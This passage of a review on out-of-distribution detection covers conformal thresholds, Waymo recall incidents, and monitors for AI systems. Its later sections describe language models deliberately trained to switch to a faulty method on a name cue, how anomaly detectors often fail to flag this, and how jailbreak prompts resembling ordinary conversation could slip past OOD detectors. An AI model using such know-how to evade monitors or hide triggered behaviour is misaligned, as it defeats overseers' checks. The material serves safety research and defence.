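Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms, or about 1 in 527, are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 while the detector still caught 95% of the novel inputs.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of alarms that are false, instead of the share of familiar inputs that cause alarms. It sorts the p-values of all $m$ inputs from lowest to highest, finds the largest $k$ for which

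$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and flags the first $k$ inputs. Here $q$ is the highest acceptable share of false alarms. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure remains valid with conformal p-values, even though all of them depend on the same calibration set. Hennhöfer and colleagues tried it on data from a space shuttle, with 1,000 calibration inputs and a limit of 20%. About 18% of the alarms were false, and the detector caught 99% of the anomalies.

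Rare novelties require far more calibration data. To flag 100 of a million inputs with a limit of 10%, their p-values must be at most 100 × 0.1 / 1,000,000, or 0.00001. A conformal p-value can't be lower than $1/(n+1)$, so the calibration set must contain at least 99,999 inputs. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) describes a smaller case, with 200 calibration inputs and exactly ten novel inputs to find, in which the procedure could flag either nothing or at least ten inputs. Flagging nothing keeps the share of false alarms at zero, so this guarantee doesn't ensure any detections either.

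### Choosing a threshold without the unknown

A developer without OOD examples must still choose a threshold. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, measured how much performance is lost when the developer doesn't know what the system will face. They tested 24 combinations of dataset, network and detector, each against nine threats, including new classes, blurred images and adversarial attacks. The detectors were meant to flag the classifier's wrong answers, whatever their cause.

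For each threat, they chose the threshold using ID images alone, ID images plus examples of that threat, ID images plus examples of the eight other threats, or all of these. They judged the results partly by the g-mean, which is the square root of the product of the share of wrong answers caught and the share of right answers accepted. A detector that catches 80% of wrong answers and accepts 90% of right ones has a g-mean of 0.85, and one that rejects everything scores zero.

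Examples of the actual threat gave the best thresholds. Without them, using ID images alone worked better than adding other threats, provided the threshold was chosen to maximize the g-mean. ID images are enough to set a threshold because the classifier gets some of them wrong. The other threats varied so much that they spread out the scores and moved the threshold away from its best position. Once all eight were included, adding the actual threat made no significant difference.

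The usual practice of accepting 95% of correct answers scored worse on the g-mean, though a larger share of its alarms were real. These comparisons rank the strategies without measuring the size of the loss, but they agree with Shafaei and colleagues' finding that detectors do worse on outliers unlike those used for tuning.

AUROC does not show how a detector will do at the chosen threshold, because it averages over all thresholds. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues constructed three imaginary detectors with the same AUROC of 0.847:

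| Detector | False alarms when it catches 95% of OOD inputs | Missed detections when it accepts 95% of ID inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60.8% | 46.5% |
| B | 46.3% | 80.1% |
| C | 62.6% | 53.7% |

Detector B raises the fewest false alarms of the three if the user requires each to catch 95% of OOD inputs, but it misses the most OOD inputs if the user allows each 5% false alarms. A conformal limit would fix the false-alarm rate of all three at about 5%. They would then miss between 46% and 80% of the OOD inputs, and the user could not tell how many without examples of such inputs.

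### Limiting missed detections with human labels

Some methods collect those examples while the system is in use. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024), people label every input that the detector flags and a small random sample of those it accepts. The method estimates what share of OOD inputs the detector accepts and adjusts the threshold to keep that share below a limit, allowing for uncertainty in the estimate. The paper's "false positives" are OOD inputs accepted as familiar, so the limit applies to missed detections.

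Such an estimate is difficult when novelties are rare. In the example with a million inputs, people would have to label all 50,090 flagged inputs. If they also labelled 1% of the accepted ones, or about 9,500, that sample would have only a 5% chance of including any of the five missed inputs.

*ASAT* (2025) uses human labels to improve both the score and the threshold. Its guarantee assumes that the OOD distribution stays the same, so existing labels cannot extend the guarantee to new kinds of input that appear later.

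## Can these detectors catch dangerous new situations?

Even without a guarantee, a detector might prevent accidents in practice. A system that detects a situation it can't handle could stop, or hand over to a person, before anything goes wrong. Dario and colleagues describe a monitor that can trigger a safe response by spotting an anomaly early as "an additional safeguard beyond traditional offline verification". Offline verification, the tests engineers run before release, covers only situations that someone thought of, so a working monitor would be most valuable in situations that nobody anticipated.

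For this to work, the dangerous situation has to look unfamiliar, and the alarm has to lead to something safer than carrying on.

### Unfamiliar and dangerous situations

Unfamiliar situations can be harmless, and familiar ones can be dangerous. Three of the examples below come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States. In those examples, "familiar" means common in everyday traffic, while in the reviews it means similar to the classifier's training data.

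| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | An ordinary taxi ride on city streets | A school bus that has stopped, with its stop arm out |
| **Unfamiliar** | Reviews of businesses, given to a film-review classifier that labels 94.4% of them correctly | A flooded lane on a road with a 40 mph speed limit |

In September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm, the folding sign that tells other drivers to wait. The incident is described in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, a manufacturer's defect report to the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. School buses are common on American roads, so a detector that compares each scene with everyday traffic is unlikely to flag one.

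A stricter threshold would not solve this, because the detector ranks situations by familiarity and the dangerous familiar ones are mixed in with far more harmless ones. The simulated perfect OOD detector had the same weakness, since it missed every mistake the classifier made on ID images.

Most dangerous situations can be familiar ones, even if unfamiliar situations are much more likely to be dangerous. Suppose 1,000 of every million situations are unfamiliar, and one in ten of those is dangerous, compared with one in a thousand of the familiar ones. Then 100 unfamiliar situations and 999 familiar ones are dangerous. A perfect detector of unfamiliar situations would catch only 9% of the dangerous ones, and nine out of ten of its alarms would be for harmless situations.

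Danger also depends on facts that aren't in the input. A landing system may receive the same runway image in a simulator and on a real approach. The detector gives the image the same familiarity score both times, but a wrong answer can cause a crash only on the real approach.

### What an alarm needs in order to prevent harm

When a dangerous situation really is unfamiliar, an alarm prevents harm only under four conditions:

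- **A suitable reference distribution.** The situation has to be unfamiliar relative to whatever the detector uses for comparison. A detector that learned from a year of traffic, floods included, may accept a flood.
- **Sensitivity to the difference that matters.** Dario and colleagues corrupted their runway images but left the aircraft's recorded position and angles unchanged, so the monitor that checks position and angles could not detect any of the corruptions. Their image monitor measured only brightness, saturation, edges and randomness. A lorry parked on the runway would probably change those very little.
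- **Time.** Two of their monitors can raise an alarm before the network processes the image. The model-scope monitor has to wait for the network's output.
- **A safe fallback.** The system, or a person, must be able to do something safer than carry on. A car can often pull over, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air.

The detector can meet each condition most of the time and still fail to prevent many accidents. If it flags 80% of dangerous situations, 70% of those alarms come early enough, and the fallback works in 90% of those cases, it prevents 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about half, of the accidents. A benchmark score measures only the first of these rates.

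A more sensitive detector would not have prevented the flooded-lane failure, because the car detected the hazard but did not respond properly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car met an impassable flooded stretch of road on 20 April 2026. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Waymo described the defect the same way, saying that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop after detecting such a lane.

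Waymo applied an interim remedy to all 3,791 affected vehicles the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This narrowed the conditions under which the cars could drive, but it did not involve detection either.

### Cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also drove into freeway construction zones several times in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains the company's own account of the first 13 incidents.

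Six happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars did not recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognized and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles, and began updating their software on 16 June. Freeway service started to resume on 25 June.

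The case can show what a detector of unfamiliar inputs would have needed, but not whether one failed, because the report does not mention one.

Everyday freeway traffic might have been the wrong reference distribution. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* calls construction zones "a daily feature of American freeways". If so, a detector that compares new scenes with everyday traffic could correctly accept a construction zone as familiar. A better reference would be the conditions in which the car is allowed to drive, because a closed lane falls outside them no matter how often the system has encountered one. Waymo took this approach in part of its remedy, changing its operations to better identify planned construction zones and reduce the chance that a car enters one.

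Detectors can also miss small changes that matter. A closed lane may differ from an open one only by a sign and a row of cones, so a score that summarizes the whole scene could change very little. To recognize the closure, a system must have learned what those objects mean.

A detector has little time to raise an alarm at freeway speeds. A car travelling at 65 mph covers about 29 metres a second and needs about 140 metres to stop if it brakes at a steady 3 metres per second squared. An alarm raised when the car reaches the cones would come too late to keep it out of the closed lane.

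The fallback is difficult too, because a car that stops in a live freeway lane creates a new hazard. Waymo attributed the May entries to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone. Some of the cars may therefore have recognized the zone and entered it anyway. For any that did, another alarm would have made no difference unless it also changed the car's priorities. The updated software gives construction zones a higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that has entered a zone.

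These changes did not end the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every market.

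Two more recalls followed within days, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other manual traffic control (Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). They covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, after vehicles in the fleet had entered closed lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

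Waymo called the November events "largely isolated incidents" and said the one on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. The department described "recurrent incursions" that earlier corrections had not fixed. The dates support the department's claim that the problem recurred. Waymo had already recalled its cars over closed lanes before November, so the hazard was known. A known hazard calls for a system trained to recognize it and respond correctly, with a detector of unfamiliar inputs as at most a backup.

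### Looking for unusual processing

A language model can answer an ordinary question in an unusual way. If its training examples had a flaw that its developers didn't notice, some cue in the question may switch it to a worse method. A detector that checks only the text would find nothing unusual in the question.

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual activity inside the model instead. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) credits the idea to a 2022 proposal by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Developers record the model's internal activity on examples they trust, then flag later cases where that activity differs. They don't need to understand all of the model's reasoning or guess the cue. In principle, such a detector could catch some of the familiar but dangerous cases, but it would miss harm that the model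 causes through its usual processing.

#### Alice and Bob

Johnston and colleagues tested this on two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which they had trained to answer in two ways. They trained both models on each of several sets of questions, which covered arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of a text and other subjects. Each question came with a name. Training examples with "Alice-like" names had correct answers, while those with "Bob-like" names had answers from a fallible rule of thumb.

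The detector then learned from the model's internal activity on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. In the test, it had to flag the Bob-like cases among harder questions, all with names it had not seen. The normal test questions were also unfamiliar, so a detector that flagged anything new would wrongly flag them too.

An earlier version of the task used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by noticing that the name wasn't Alice. Adding more names made detection worse or no better on every question set except modular addition (where numbers wrap around, as on a clock).

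They tried many combinations of features and scores. The table gives the average AUROC over the question sets for seven of them. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly drawn Bob-like case looks more anomalous than a randomly drawn Alice-like one. A dash means the paper gives no average for that model.

| What the detector examined | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activity | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
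| Internal activity | local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Estimated effect of parts of the network on the answer | local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Estimated effect of those parts on a small classifier that predicts the answer | local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | number of active features never seen in the trusted examples | – | 0.737 |
| Similarity to the activity that common misconceptions produce | output of a trained classifier | 0.642 | – |
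| Answers to a rephrased question | size of the change | 0.506 | – |

The second row gives results for an established outlier score applied to the network's activity. More elaborate features did only slightly better for Mistral and no better for Llama. The estimated effects in the third row approximate how the answer would change if part of the network's activity were replaced, for instance by its average.

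These detectors learned only from trusted examples, as a detector must if it is to catch unusual behaviour the first time it occurs. Johnston and colleagues also tried an easier setting in which the detector could learn from the test cases too, without labels. The best average score in that setting was 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. This approach suits developers who can collect some bad cases and then improve the detector, but not those whose system could cause a disaster the first time it fails.

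#### No detector worked everywhere

The averages hide large differences between subjects.

| Question set | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

The best detectors separated the two kinds of case perfectly on addition, but the average detector was about as good as guessing on sentiment for both models. The "best" columns are optimistic because they give the highest of many results, and a developer without labelled Bob-like cases would not know which detector to pick.

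Some of Llama's low detection scores on other subjects arose because the model never learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was nothing to detect. This does not explain the low scores on populations and sentiment, where it had learned the difference. Detection was also worse on Llama, the more capable of the two models, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

Harmless novelty seems to have caused some of the failures. In the science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy trusted examples and "false" for over 99% of the hard test examples. This unintended shift affected both normal and Bob-like cases. For Mistral, the average AUROC on these questions was 0.524, even though normal and Bob-like cases were well separated in the model's internal activity. But the detectors did well on Mistral for the population questions, which had a similar shift.

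The alarms also did not depend much on whether the answer was wrong. Bob's rule of thumb sometimes gives the correct answer. With the local outlier factor on Mistral's internal activity, the AUROC was 0.841 on questions where the two methods agree and 0.807 where they disagree. The detector was responding to the unusual method. This can be useful because a warning may come before the method causes an error, but an operator would have to investigate many alarms where the answer was correct.

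Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes use probably requires better detectors and better tests. The evidence supports this caution, because detection was unreliable even though they had deliberately trained the unusual behaviour into the models with simple cues. Behaviour that arises by accident might be easier or harder to detect, and these experiments cannot show which.

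### Harmful prompts as unfamiliar inputs

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model do something its developers trained it to refuse. Suresh and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders to measure the effect of typos, also treat jailbreaks as OOD inputs. They report that successful jailbreaks, like typos, activate more of a model's internal features than ordinary prompts do, and that the autoencoder flags them as OOD. The check can run before the model begins its response, which leaves time to act. A safe fallback is also easier than on a freeway, because a chatbot can decline to answer or pass the request to a person.

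They also used the finding to make the model more resistant to jailbreaks, by training it to respond differently along the internal directions that jailbreaks exploit. They report that the model kept its general reasoning ability.

The main difficulty is again that the detectors measure how unfamiliar an input is, not how dangerous it is. The same study counts typos and unusual styles of language as OOD, so a high score could come from a harmless message as well as an attack. A harmful request in plain, correct English might get a low score because its form is ordinary. An attacker who knew about the detector would also have a reason to look for prompts that resemble ordinary conversation.

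Safety software for language models usually checks for harm more directly. Dong and colleagues list toxicity and out-of-distribution inputs as separate requirements. All six packages they compare address toxicity, but only one addresses OOD inputs. Llama Guard, for example, is a language model that sorts requests and responses into harm categories that the user chooses, so it can flag a harmful request even when the wording is familiar. But Dong and colleagues note that its reliability is not guaranteed, because its decisions depend on how well the model interprets the categories.

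A safety classifier of this kind is itself a trained model and can receive unfamiliar inputs, so an OOD detector could have a more modest use as a check on the classifier. An alarm would mean that the classifier's "safe" label may have no basis in its training, and a person could review the request. This would be a form of failure detection. The detector would need to be sensitive to the differences that cause that classifier to make errors, without having to recognize harm itself.

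Flagged inputs can also be useful as later training data. Suresh and colleagues sorted texts with typos by how unfamiliar they were to a small model, divided them into ten equal groups, and trained the model further on one group at a time. Training on groups above the 70th percentile of unfamiliarity gave a final error more than 3% lower than training on the most familiar group, and reached a comparable error in two thirds of the training steps. A developer who collects unfamiliar inputs for later training needs neither a quick warning nor a safe fallback, so only two of the four conditions apply.

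### One layer among several

The best argument for an imperfect detector is that it can be used alongside other safeguards. Engineers routinely combine safeguards that each miss some dangers, and a detector that catches a third of the dangers all the others miss would be well worth having.

Dario and colleagues arranged their three landing monitors one after another. The first, which checks the operating conditions, uses explicit rules that engineers can verify and certify. The other two, an image monitor and a model-scope monitor, rely on statistical patterns in the training data.

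How much a new detector adds to existing safeguards depends on how many of the dangers they miss it can catch. Suppose the existing safeguards miss 10 of every 1,000 dangerous situations, and a new detector catches 30% of dangerous situations overall. If its successes are independent of theirs, it catches 3 of the 10. If it catches only the obvious dangers that they already catch, all 10 still get through.

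Detectors that resemble each other are likely to have this problem. In experiments by Johnston and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, applied to the same internal activity, tended to succeed and fail in the same places. Their results had a correlation of 0.97 across question sets and network layers. Their correlation with the detector based on effects on the answer was only 0.60, and that detector sometimes did modestly better than chance where the others failed. But simply combining the two kinds of feature did not improve the average result.

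#### What would count as evidence

Dario and colleagues use three measures that suit this question. Safety gain is the share of all inputs on which the model is wrong and the monitors reject its answer. Residual hazard is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitors accept its answer. Availability cost is the share on which the model is right and the monitors reject its answer. The figures below are for their three monitors together on ordinary test images.

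| | Monitors reject | Monitors accept |
|---|---|---|
| Network wrong | 9.7% (safety gain) | 10.5% (residual hazard) |
| Network right | 31.1% (availability cost) | 48.7% |

A monitor that rejects everything has the largest possible safety gain, so a large gain alone doesn't show that a detector is good. A fairer test is to compare the monitor with random rejection at the same rate. These monitors rejected 40.8% of all images and had a safety gain of 9.7%, only slightly more than the 8.2% that random rejection would have given.

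To judge what one monitor adds, testers should compare the whole system with and without it. The first two monitors caught errors on 4.6% and 4.1% of images, so together they caught errors on at most 8.7%. All three together caught errors on 9.7%, so the third added at least 1.0 percentage point. It added at most 4.0 points, the share it caught alone. The exact figure depends on how many of those errors the first two also caught.

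The test must also include dangerous situations that were not used to design the detector or set its threshold. Johnston and colleagues add that the test should closely resemble the intended task, because their detectors' performance changed so much from one subject to another. Average safety records cannot replace such a test. Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but that figure covers all the driving its cars do with passengers, so it is weak evidence about closed lanes.

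Testers could run a driving system's detector on recorded sensor data from the 13 construction-zone entries and check whether it raised an alarm early enough for the car to stop. They could also count its alarms over many hours of ordinary freeway driving, because when a danger is rare, nearly all alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low.

Thirteen incidents are too few to establish much. Even if they were independent, a detector that misses 20% of such cases would catch all 13 about one time in eighteen. These incidents were not independent, since seven happened on one day in one region and five on another day in Phoenix. Testers would need many more incidents, from different places and of different kinds, or realistic staged ones.

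Finally, the evidence has to cover how the system responds after an alarm, because the car that slowed for the flooded lane would have passed a test of detection alone. California's Department of Motor Vehicles wants proof that Waymo's system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it reopens the freeways to the company.
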